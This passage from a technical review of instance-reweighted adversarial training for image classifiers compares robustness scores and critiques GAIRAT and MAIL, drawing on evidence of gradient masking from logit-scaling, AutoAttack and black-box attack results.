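If the attack never succeeds, $t$ is the last step. A large drop counts as a sign of safety, because the attack had to change the output a lot before the prediction changed. With two classes, the true-class probability at the boundary is 0.5, so PM-dif is about half of PM-nat. Wang and colleagues focused their experiments on the other two margins, partly because PM-dif and PM-nat mean nearly the same thing.

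In the example, PM-dif makes B look safer than A, although the attack succeeds on B and fails on A. For B, the true class's probability must be below 0.50 when another class overtakes it, so the drop is more than 0.40. For A, the attack ends without success after a drop of 0.35, which only shows how far the attack got and is less than the distance to the boundary. C is misclassified from the start, so its PM-dif is about zero. PM-dif also depends on the attack's path, because $t$ does, although Wang and colleagues describe their margins as independent of the path.

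The KL divergence from the natural to the adversarial output, which TRADES uses as a penalty, can also measure how vulnerable an input is. Fakorede and colleagues pair it with the natural true-class probability, which contains no information about how an attack affects a particular input. Computing the divergence requires the network's outputs on both the natural and adversarial images. TRADES already computes both, but standard adversarial training needs an extra forward pass on the natural image.

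The divergence also increases when the output changes in harmless ways. If the output goes from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.01, 0.09), the true class's probability stays at 0.90, but the divergence is 0.18.

### Where the scores disagree

| Score | A | B | C | Most fragile | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | C | A and B |
| PM-nat | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.10 | C | A and B |
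| PM-adv | 0.15 | −0.55 | −0.43 | B | A |
| PM-dif | 0.35 | over 0.40 | about 0 | C | B |
| KL divergence | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.07 | B | C |

By KL divergence, C is the safest input, although the network misclassifies it both with and without the attack. The attack barely changes its output because the true class already has a low probability. A fourth input, whose output goes from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.76, 0.20, 0.04), also has a divergence of 0.07, but the network still classifies it correctly under attack, with a margin of 0.56. A small natural-adversarial gap can therefore mean either that an input is robust or that the network had already misclassified it, so any weight based on the gap needs the natural output as well.

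Fakorede, Atsague and Tian state a theorem that would remove part of this conflict. According to the theorem, if one input has a higher natural loss than another, the same attack raises the first input's loss by more. Input C is a counterexample. Its natural loss is 0.92, compared with 0.11 for A and B, but the attack raises its loss by only 0.47, compared with 0.49 for A and 1.50 for B. The theorem's conditions allow a network with these outputs, so the theorem doesn't hold in general.

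Inputs with a lower true-class probability may still tend to be more vulnerable, because the cross-entropy loss responds more strongly to changes in their logits and so gives an attack a larger gradient to follow. That advantage disappears if their logits are less sensitive to changes in the image than those of other inputs.

### When the logit margin can stand in for distance

The logit margin needs no attack, so it would be a very convenient score if it ranked inputs in the same order as distance does. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network *margin-consistent* if, for every pair of inputs,

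$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the distance to the nearest change of prediction, and $d_{\text{out}}$, the logit margin, is the gap between the two highest logits. They prove that a network has this property exactly when, for every budget, some cutoff on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones without error. If both measures rank the inputs in the same order, the cutoff is the logit margin of an input whose $d_{\text{in}}$ equals the budget. If they rank even one pair differently, a budget between the pair's two values of $d_{\text{in}}$ makes one input fragile and the other robust. The fragile input has the larger logit margin, so no cutoff can classify both correctly.

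The reason to expect anything like this in practice starts with the network's last layer, which is linear. In the space of features that this layer receives, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the distance to it is

$$\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the layer's weights for the two classes. (The norm in the denominator depends on how one measures distance.) If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space.

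The earlier layers must also preserve the order of distances. Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesise that these layers stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the boundary. They found that distances between images correlate with distances between features, which in turn correlate with the logit margin. Limiting how fast the output can change wouldn't be enough, because it keeps the logit margin small for an input near the boundary but doesn't force the margin to be large for an input far away.

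Margin consistency doesn't seem to come from high robustness. The standard ResNet-18 had only 36.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its correlation between distance and logit margin was 0.75. A WideResNet-28-10 with 67.73% accuracy had a similar correlation of 0.73. In the two networks where the correlation was weak, the features still contained information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network on the features of 5,000 training images and the images' estimated distances. Using its output in place of the logit margin raised the correlation with distance from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other.

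These results support using logit margins to find fragile inputs in a finished network. Applying the results to training requires two further assumptions. One is that the probability margin behaves like the logit margin, but these margins can rank inputs differently when there are more than two classes. For example, an output of (0.71, 0.28, 0.01) has a probability margin of 0.43 and a logit margin of 0.93, while an output of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has a smaller probability margin, 0.40, but a larger logit margin, 1.10.

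The other assumption is that the link also holds during training. Ngnawé and colleagues measured test images on finished networks, but a training method has to score training images on a network that is still changing. They also warn that very long training may weaken the link, because the features of all the images in a class then become nearly identical.

### Difficulty over a whole training run

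The scores above describe one network at one moment. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average each input's adversarial loss over all training epochs and then rank the inputs. With $\bar{L}(x)$ for the average loss and $\tilde{x}$ for an input drawn at random from the same set, the difficulty rank is

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big).$$

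This is the share of inputs with a higher average loss, with ties counting half. Despite the name, $d$ is close to 0 for the hardest inputs and close to 1 for the easiest. If A, B and C made up the whole set and kept their adversarial losses of 0.60, 1.61 and 1.39 throughout, their ranks would be 0.83, 0.17 and 0.50.

Training computes the losses anyway, but the score is complete only when the run ends, so using it from the start of training requires an earlier run. The average also doesn't reflect the order of events, so an input that the network learns late can have the same rank as one that it learns early and then forgets.

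We also can't tell from a high loss what caused it. Liu and colleagues looked at the easiest and hardest images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The easiest images in each class were very similar, while the hardest were more varied, and some were ambiguous or even mislabelled. This gives some support to the idea that bad labels cause fragility, although the evidence comes from inspecting examples rather than counting bad labels.

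### How much of a ranking belongs to the image

Liu and colleagues treat difficulty as an intrinsic property of an image for a given type of attack. The earlier *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) sorted images in a similar way, calling an image easy if different classifiers agree on it and robust if its adversarial version keeps the same prediction. If difficulty were a property of the image, researchers could score a dataset once and reuse the scores for any network.

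To test this, Liu and colleagues computed $d$ under different conditions and took the average absolute difference between the ranks. For two unrelated rankings, this average would be about 0.33, though they give 0.375.

| Comparison | Average difference in $d$ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained for 100 or 200 epochs | 0.023 |
| ResNet-18 (100 epochs) and a 34-layer WideResNet | 0.036 |
| Two runs of ResNet-18, both with PGD | 0.086 |
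| Training with FGSM or with PGD | 0.168 |
| Training without attacks or with PGD | 0.171 |
| PGD and reduced image contrast | 0.308 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network's design and the length of training have little influence. The first two rows seem to show this, but they probably describe training without attacks. In the comparison of designs, two runs of the same ResNet-18 differ by 0.0189, the same figure that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for natural inputs. With PGD, two such runs differ by 0.0857, so repeating adversarial training without changing the design moves an image by almost nine percentile places on average. It is unclear how much a change of design would add.

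The type of perturbation matters more. The ranking under PGD correlates moderately with the ranking without attacks and hardly at all with the ranking under reduced contrast.

Raina and Gales found much closer agreement between attacks than Liu and colleagues did. They ranked images by the smallest successful perturbation under FGSM and under five other attacks, including PGD and CW, and the rank correlations were between about 0.82 and 0.95. The two results are compatible because Raina and Gales used different attacks on the same network. Liu and colleagues trained a new network for each type of attack, so the differences they found include the effect of training. Raina and Gales also used only ordinary networks, and PGD and CW can disagree sharply about some robust networks trained with instance weights.

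Some robustness carries over between ordinary networks. Raina and Gales also used their detectors to find images that were robust on all three networks used to train the detectors and on a fourth. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of relevant images found. On CIFAR-10, the detectors reached 0.25, while scores based on confidence reached at most 0.09. When the task was to find every image that was robust on the fourth network, regardless of the others, confidence did better, reaching 0.50 compared with 0.44 for the detectors. On CIFAR-100, the detectors did better on both tasks. The CIFAR-10 result is consistent with part of an image's robustness being common to all the networks and part being specific to one.

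Crawford and colleagues found evidence of such a mixture in a robust network. Their score is low when an attack barely affects other networks trained the same way with different seeds. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 42.8% at a budget of 5/255 to 24.5% at 16/255. In a separate test, they followed the gradients of the other networks until the robust network's prediction changed. This took an average perturbation of about 13/255, well above the usual budget.

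Small perturbations therefore seem to exploit weaknesses specific to one network more often than large perturbations do. If so, attack distance may be especially sensitive to the random seed, because it depends on the smallest perturbation that works.

Some of these weaknesses may not last from one epoch to the next. On an ordinary network, Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. About 86% of the examples went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of those made by plain PGD. Training usually flips and crops each image at random in every epoch, so an image's score could change between epochs even if the network didn't, at least where the attack relies on a weakness of this kind. Averaging over epochs, as Liu and colleagues do, would smooth out these changes,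 but only averaging over several networks could remove the influence of the seed, and that would multiply the computation needed for training.

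## Weighting by the number of attack steps an input withstands

Nearly all later papers on instance reweighting compare their methods with geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which weights inputs by the step count κ. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, reported a gain of almost six points in accuracy under PGD. In the same year, other researchers found that networks trained with GAIRAT do worse than ordinary adversarially trained ones under several other attacks.

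### The case for unequal weights

Instance reweighting makes one change to adversarial training. It multiplies each input's loss by a weight $\omega_i$:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \, L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) \qquad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i = 1.$$

The attack that produces $x_i'$ stays the same. Because the weights must average 1, raising one input's weight requires lowering others. In standard adversarial training, every weight is 1.

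The argument for GAIRAT starts from limited network capacity. A ResNet-18 can fit all the CIFAR-10 training images without attacks. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* found that networks hardly reached zero training error within 100 epochs when the images were attacked, and that much larger networks reduced the error only by a small factor. At a budget of 16/255, the network had difficulty fitting even the natural images. The paper proposes that this happens because adversarial training has to keep the output stable in a whole neighbourhood around each image, which takes far more capacity than fitting the image alone. If capacity is scarce, training should devote it to the images near the decision boundary, because these determine where the boundary runs. The paper compares this to the support vector machine, an older classifier whose boundary depends only on the training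 points nearest to it.

High training error after 100 epochs could also mean that the network needs more time, and the paper acknowledges that training for long enough would help. The capacity argument also doesn't establish how far to reduce the weight of an image that withstands the attack, since such an image may stay robust only because the network keeps training on it.

Cross-entropy already treats inputs unequally. An input with a true-class probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with 0.20 has a loss of 1.61. The paper argues that the loss still needs weights because of a *blocking effect*. An adversarially trained network learns from examples chosen to maximise its loss, so it learns to prevent large losses. The size of the loss then becomes a poorer guide to which inputs matter, and κ is meant to supply the missing information.

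The paper supports the blocking effect by reasoning and does not compare weights based on κ with weights based on the loss. Later evidence suggests that the loss is still informative. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes each weight proportional to an exponential of the input's adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, this method reached between 57.65% and 58.71% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 54.81% for GAIRAT and 49.29% for standard adversarial training. The method also changes how the attack is computed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but weights based on the loss would be unlikely to produce a larger gain than weights based on κ if the loss no longer distinguished between inputs.

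### From κ to a weight

GAIRAT processes each batch of training images as follows:

1. Attack every image with $K$ steps of PGD and record κ, the number of steps it withstands.
2. Convert each κ into a weight.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
4. Update the network on the weighted sum of the adversarial losses.

The main weight function is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

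The tanh function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, so the weight falls from nearly 1 at κ = 0 to nearly 0 at κ = $K$. The constant λ sets where the weight falls. With ten attack steps, lowering λ by 1 moves the halfway point one step earlier. A very large λ gives every input the same weight, as in standard adversarial training.

Take inputs A, B and C from the previous section, and suppose that the attack on B first succeeds after four steps. With λ = −1 and $K$ = 10, the expression inside tanh is simply 4 − κ:

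| Input | κ | Weight | Weight scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kept under attack) | 10 | 0.000006 | 0.00001 |
| B (lost under attack) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C (already wrong) | 0 | 0.9997 | 2.0 |

A has almost no influence on training, although it survived the attack with a probability margin of only 0.15 and its adversarial loss of 0.60 makes up about a sixth of the total for the three inputs. Standard adversarial training would keep trying to widen that margin. C counts twice as much as B, even though B has the higher loss under attack, because every input that the network misclassifies from the start has κ = 0. The paper mentions that badly misclassified images could be discarded as outliers, but its method gives them large weights. Mislabelled images that the network recognises correctly therefore get the highest possible weight.

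GAIRAT recounts κ each time an image comes up, so an input like A regains weight if its margin shrinks until PGD succeeds early. But its weight doesn't rise because of failures that PGD can't find.

Many images are in A's position. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2 in a GAIRAT network, which corresponds to κ = 5 or more when λ = −1. Normalisation then increases the influence of the rest. If four-fifths of a batch had weights near 0 and the others had weights near 1, dividing by the average would multiply the larger weights by five, and about 26 images in a batch of 128 would supply nearly all of the update.

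The weights apply only after a burn-in because, early in training, the network's decision boundary is a poor guide to which images will end up close to it. In the main experiments, the burn-in lasts until the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), which is 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and 60 of 120 for WRN-32-10, a wide network slightly shallower than WRN-34-10.

GAIRAT's developers also tried a linear weight, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and a sigmoid, another S-shaped curve. With λ = −1, A's weight would be 0.09 under the linear function and 0.0025 under the sigmoid. The steepest function, tanh, gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. It is equivalent to the sigmoid with twice the slope. Lower values of λ and shorter burn-ins also raised PGD-20 accuracy but somewhat reduced natural accuracy.

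In these experiments, moving further from equal weights improved the PGD score. We would expect this if the weights made the network more robust or if they produced gradient masking, and tuning a method on PGD-20 can't distinguish between the two.

### The reported gains

The main results are for WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with λ = 0, which is slightly milder than the setting in the example. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with 40 steps from each of five random starts. The figures are medians of five runs:

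| Method | Network tested | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Best | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| Standard adversarial training | Last | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |

GAIRAT raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 5.85 points but lowered natural accuracy by 1.17 points. Its developers also combined it with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops each attack soon after it first succeeds. The combination reached 88.59% natural accuracy and 56.21% robust accuracy under PGD-20, both higher than with standard adversarial training. From this, they conjectured that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inevitable.

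In the table, switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers the accuracy of standard adversarial training by about 0.7 points, but it lowers GAIRAT's by 2.2 points for the best network and 3.4 for the last. The difference is larger for GAIR-TRADES, a version of TRADES that applies the weights to the loss on natural images. With WRN-34-10, GAIR-TRADES beat TRADES by 6.9 points under PGD-20 (63.32% to 56.43%) but by only 2.4 under PGD+ (56.77% to 54.33%), so a modestly stronger attack of the same type removed about two-thirds of the gain.

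### The logit-scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested GAIRAT with a very small change to PGD. They multiplied the logits by a constant α before computing the loss. Since this leaves the order of the classes unchanged, it can't alter any prediction. It only alters the gradient that PGD follows. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found that GAIRAT did worst at α = 10:

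| Network | PGD-20 as published | PGD-20 with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

For standard adversarial training and FAT, ordinary PGD (α = 1) was the strongest version of the attack. Using the lowest figure for each method moves GAIRAT from seven points above standard adversarial training to almost three below it.

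The ten-point fall is approximate because GAIRAT's developers published the 53.76% figure for their last network, while Hitaj and colleagues trained a new one for their test. Hitaj and colleagues also ran the full range of α themselves, so the opposite responses of GAIRAT and the other two methods don't depend on the published figures.

Hitaj and colleagues explain that the larger logits make the output more sharply peaked and strengthen the gradient. Strength alone shouldn't matter much, since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. The more important effect is probably on the gradient's direction. With scaled logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

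$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = \alpha \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^{(\alpha)} \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j^{(\alpha)}$ is its probability after scaling. Each wrong class pulls the attack in the direction that would raise its own logit relative to the true class, and its pull is proportional to its probability.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its strongest rival has 0.8, and the other eight classes have 0. At α = 1, the rival supplies 22% of the total weight in the sum. The other eight classes supply the remaining 78%, although they are much further from overtaking the true class, so PGD mostly moves in unhelpful directions. At α = 10, the rival's share is 99.7%, and PGD moves toward the nearest decision boundary.

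If the logits are far apart, scaling has the opposite effect. With a gap of 5 between the top two classes, the rival has a probability below 1% at α = 1 and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at α = 10. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers then rounds the true-class probability to exactly 1, and most of the gradient disappears. This would explain why the other two networks look more robust at α = 10. GAIRAT's logits must typically be closer together, or scaling would have weakened the attack on it too. A plausible reason is that once an image withstands most of the steps, its weight is so small that training barely pushes its logits further apart.

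On this account, the test is also related to the CW attack, whose loss depends only on the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. As α grows, scaled cross-entropy moves the attack in the same direction as the CW loss. On WRN-32-10, Wang and colleagues measured 45.57% accuracy for GAIRAT under CW, close to the 43.89% that Hitaj and colleagues measured with scaling on a different network.

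Adding steps to PGD doesn't expose the problem. GAIRAT's developers ran it with up to 100 steps, and accuracy stopped falling. Hitaj and colleagues point out that 200 very small steps hardly lower accuracy either. Each additional step follows the same poorly directed gradient, so convergence shows only that this version of PGD can't lower accuracy any further.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later examined the weaknesses of cross-entropy attacks more generally and attributes the overestimates to rounding errors in the gradient. It shows that the error depends on the gap between the two highest logits, and it rescales the logits before every step to keep the error small. In effect, this replaces the single α of Hitaj and colleagues with one that adapts to each image as the attack proceeds.

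On 14 of 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks, 100 attack steps with their loss gave accuracy 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than 100 steps with plain cross-entropy. For the TRADES WRN-34-10, accuracy fell from 55.21% to 53.27%, close to AutoAttack's 53.08%. On the remaining network, a ResNet-18 trained with neural level sets, it fell from 79.12% to 40.12%. The fall of about ten points for GAIRAT is therefore well outside the usual range but far smaller than the largest.

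Yu and colleagues did not test GAIRAT, and their diagnosis probably doesn't fit it well. Rounding errors are most serious when the top two logits are far apart, but GAIRAT's response to α suggests that its top two logits are close together. Rescaling can also miss a large part of an overestimate of robustness. For a network trained with MMA, accuracy was 47.05% under the rescaled attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

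### AutoAttack results

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their network, but several later papers did so on networks of their own. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18. "AT" is standard adversarial training, and PGD has 100 steps in the first two rows and 20 in the others:

| Source | AT, PGD | GAIRAT, PGD | AT, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues | 51.58% | 54.91% | 47.92% | 32.89% |
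| Wang and colleagues | 48.91% | 54.81% | 44.90% | 33.35% |
| Gao and colleagues | 51.16% | 56.29% | 48.57% | 32.57% |
| Sow and colleagues (probably ResNet-18) | 49.29% | 54.81% | 45.22% | 41.10% |

In every row, GAIRAT is better than standard adversarial training under PGD and worse under AutoAttack. The size of the AutoAttack loss is much less certain, ranging from 4 to 16 points. The highest GAIRAT figure is puzzling. Sow and colleagues report the same natural accuracy (83.22%) and PGD accuracy (54.81%) for GAIRAT as Wang and colleagues do for ResNet-18, yet their AutoAttack figures differ by nearly eight points. Wang and colleagues also give two different AutoAttack figures, 33.35% in one comparison and 36.32% in another.

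Differences in training settings, the choice of network to test, or the version of AutoAttack could all contribute, so comparisons are safe only within one table. A new method with 44% accuracy under AutoAttack would beat GAIRAT by 11 points in one of these papers and by 3 in another, and would lose to standard adversarial training in all four.

Wider networks show the same reversal. Fakorede and colleagues measured 42.29% for GAIRAT and 51.90% for standard adversarial training with WRN-34-10, and Wang and colleagues measured 40.30% and 48.46% with WRN-32-10. Gao and colleagues report a much smaller difference for WRN-32-10 (44.63% and 46.21%), but their AutoAttack result for GAIRAT has the same mean and standard deviation as their CW result, which may be a copying error.

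Black-box attacks provide more direct evidence of gradient masking. On WRN-34-10, Fakorede and colleagues found that standard adversarial training had 54.45% accuracy under PGD-100 and 60.12% under Square Attack, which is the normal order. GAIRAT reversed it, with 57.09% under PGD-100 but 51.97% under Square Attack and 52.15% under SPSA, another black-box attack. Fakorede and colleagues take the reversal as a possible sign of masking, and together with the logit-scaling test it makes a strong case.

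Even the gain under PGD doesn't extend to every dataset. The original experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Fakorede and colleagues reproduced the gain on both. But on CIFAR-100 they measured 25.74% accuracy for GAIRAT under PGD-100, compared with 28.57% for standard adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, GAIRAT was almost seven percentage points lower under PGD-20. Sow and colleagues also found it less accurate than standard adversarial training on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. GAIRAT also did worse under AutoAttack on all four datasets. It is unclear why the PGD gain disappears. One possible reason is that a network with lower natural accuracy has more inputs with κ = 0, all of which get the maximum weight.

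### Whether training on PGD explains the drop

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges in its conclusion that its method, GAIRAT, doesn't work equally well against all attacks. It argues that training on one attack can't be expected to protect against every other, and suggests including more attacks in training as future work. Elsewhere, it reports that the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training falls to around 40% under CW, which it attributes to the mismatch between that attack and PGD.

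The general point is reasonable, but it can't account for the difference between the two methods, because both train on PGD. The later papers also don't show both falling to around 40%. On ResNet-18 under CW, they report accuracies of 49.74% to 51.75% for standard adversarial training and 39.86% to 45.77% for GAIRAT. The logit-scaling test doesn't use a very different attack either, only PGD on cross-entropy with a single constant changed.

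Gao and colleagues tested the reply more directly by generating GAIRAT's training examples with CW. Accuracy under CW still fell as before. They also selected the 10,000 most vulnerable training images under PGD and under CW, and the two sets differed. They conclude that κ is suited only to PGD and that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. If so, a weight based on one attack can remove training images that another attack would easily break.

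Their other experiments suggest that the near-zero weights cause much of GAIRAT's loss under AutoAttack. In one variant, they weighted PGD examples by $2\sqrt{1 - p_y(x')}$, where $p_y(x')$ is the true-class probability under attack. This gives A a weight of 1.34 and B a weight of 1.79 before normalisation, so B counts about 1.3 times as much as A, compared with about 80,000 times in the GAIRAT example. Relative to standard adversarial training, this variant gained 1.5 points under PGD and lost 0.85 under AutoAttack, while GAIRAT gained 5.1 and lost 16.

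Their full method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), trains on both PGD and CW examples and sets a minimum on each image's total weight. Adding the minimum raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.80% to 48.60%, almost the same as the 48.57% of standard adversarial training. Keeping every image in training thus avoided the loss under AutoAttack, but reweighting brought no clear gain there. Fakorede and colleagues also suspect that GAIRAT gives too little influence to the less vulnerable images.

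GAIRAT's developers reported one result that seems to contradict all this, though the gain was 11 of the 10,000 test images. Their WRN-28-10, trained with 500,000 additional images labeled by another classifier, had 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same network trained on the same images by robust self-training (RST), the method they had modified, had 59.53%. Natural accuracy was slightly lower with their method, at 89.36% compared with 89.69%.

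The additional images explain why the score is so much higher than GAIRAT's other AutoAttack results. The objective was also different. RST uses the TRADES loss, and the modified version replaces its KL term with

$$\omega \, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{PGD}} + (1 - \omega) \, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{CW}},$$

where the two divergences compare the natural output with the outputs on a PGD example and on a CW example. The two weights always add up to 1, so no image loses influence overall. An input like A, with ω = 0.000006, trains almost entirely on its CW example instead of dropping out. Here κ decides which attack an image trains on, while the total weight of its robust loss stays the same as in RST.

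## Weighting by the probability margin

GAIRAT's weaker results under AutoAttack could come from its score, κ, or from the steep function that turns the score into a weight. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the score. Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL, NeurIPS 2021), keeps GAIRAT's weighted loss and burn-in but computes the weights from the probability margin.

### The case against step counts

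As described earlier, they object that κ depends on the attack's path, takes only a few values, and has a highest value with more than one meaning. The stronger attack that broke an image PGD couldn't break can't simply replace PGD for computing κ. At each step it searches for the most damaging step size between 4/255 and 6/255, so its steps differ in length and the number of steps no longer measures distance.

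Wang and colleagues also grouped the training images by κ and compared the groups' natural margins (PM-nat). Images with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had nearly the same typical margin, and the groups contained many outliers. This shows that the two scores rate images differently, but not which one is right, since the comparison doesn't include the attack distance.

The first objection also partly applies to PM-adv, the margin under attack. If PGD stalls on a fragile image, MAIL gives that image a small weight, as GAIRAT does.

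### From a margin to a weight

MAIL converts the margin into a weight with a sigmoid:

$$\tilde\omega_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\text{PM}_i - b)}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{m\,\tilde\omega_i}{\sum_j \tilde\omega_j}$$

The bias $b$ is the margin at which the weight is half its maximum, and the slope γ sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. The second formula makes the weights in a batch of $m$ inputs average 1. The burn-in lasts 74 of the 100 epochs, so the weights affect only the last quarter of training, after the first cut in the learning rate.

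MAIL-AT applies these weights to the adversarial loss of standard adversarial training. MAIL-TRADES applies them only to the KL term of TRADES and leaves the natural loss alone:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta\,\omega_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence between the natural and adversarial outputs. The code that Wang and colleagues released uses γ = 10 and b = −0.5 for MAIL-AT but γ = 2 and b = 0 for MAIL-TRADES. For the three example inputs, these settings give very different weights:

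| Input | PM-adv | MAIL-AT weight | Scaled to average 1 | MAIL-TRADES weight | Scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (kept under attack) | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| B (lost under attack) | −0.55 | 0.62 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| C (already wrong) | −0.43 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 1.12 |

MAIL-AT weights B about 400 times as heavily as A, while MAIL-TRADES weights B only 1.8 times as heavily. Every input that is still classified correctly after PGD has a positive margin, so its MAIL-AT weight is below 0.007 before normalisation. MAIL-AT therefore gives these inputs almost as little influence as GAIRAT does.

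The paper's text lists steeper settings than the code, with γ = 30 and b = −0.07 for MAIL-AT and γ = 5 and b = 0.05 for MAIL-TRADES. The contrast remains because A still gets a weight of about 0.001 under MAIL-AT, and B counts 2.5 times as much as A under MAIL-TRADES.

With the settings from the code, MAIL-AT gives B a larger weight than C, the reverse of GAIRAT's order. Like GAIRAT, it gives very large weights to mislabelled images whose true class the network predicts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that label errors may harm MAIL more than they harm standard adversarial training.

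### Results with and without TRADES

On CIFAR-10, MAIL improved accuracy under PGD with both base losses, but improved accuracy under AutoAttack only with TRADES:

| Network | Method | Natural | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
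| ResNet-18 | MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |
| WRN-32-10 | Standard adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-AT | 84.83% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-TRADES | 84.00% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

MAIL-AT avoids GAIRAT's collapse but performs slightly worse than training without weighting. It also shows a milder form of GAIRAT's reversal between attacks. On ResNet-18, its accuracy was 47.81% under CW, more than seven points lower than under PGD, while standard adversarial training was more accurate under CW (51.61%) than under PGD.

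On ResNet-18, MAIL-TRADES gained 2.5 points over TRADES under AutoAttack and lost 2.2 points of natural accuracy. On the larger network, it lost about as much natural accuracy but gained only 0.5 points under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 gain is uncertain and could be as small as 1.4 points, because different tables and versions of the paper give AutoAttack figures of 49.54%, 50.03% and 50.60% for MAIL-TRADES.

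Results on the other datasets were similar. On SVHN, MAIL-TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.74% to 49.10%, while natural accuracy fell by four points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.1 points. MAIL-AT gained almost 11 points under PGD on SVHN but lost 5.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it lost 2.3 points under AutoAttack.

### What the choice of score contributes

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with weights based on κ, PM-nat or PM-adv. With standard adversarial training, AutoAttack accuracy was 36.32% for κ, 44.25% for PM-nat and 44.10% for PM-adv. The κ runs used GAIRAT's weight function, so they differed from the other runs in both the score and the function.

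Still, near-zero weights for surviving inputs can't explain the whole eight-point difference, because MAIL-AT also assigns such weights. A more likely cause is how the methods treat inputs that PGD breaks late. GAIRAT gives an input with κ = 8 almost no weight (0.0003 when λ = −1), however wrong the network's final output is, whereas MAIL's weights depend only on that output.

It is more surprising that PM-nat did about as well as PM-adv, since PM-nat doesn't distinguish A from B. With TRADES, PM-nat reached 49.52%. PM-adv reached 49.54% in one version of the paper and was about one point ahead of PM-nat in the version that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS. These experiments, which leave out PM-dif, therefore give little evidence that knowing how each input fares under attack improves the weights.

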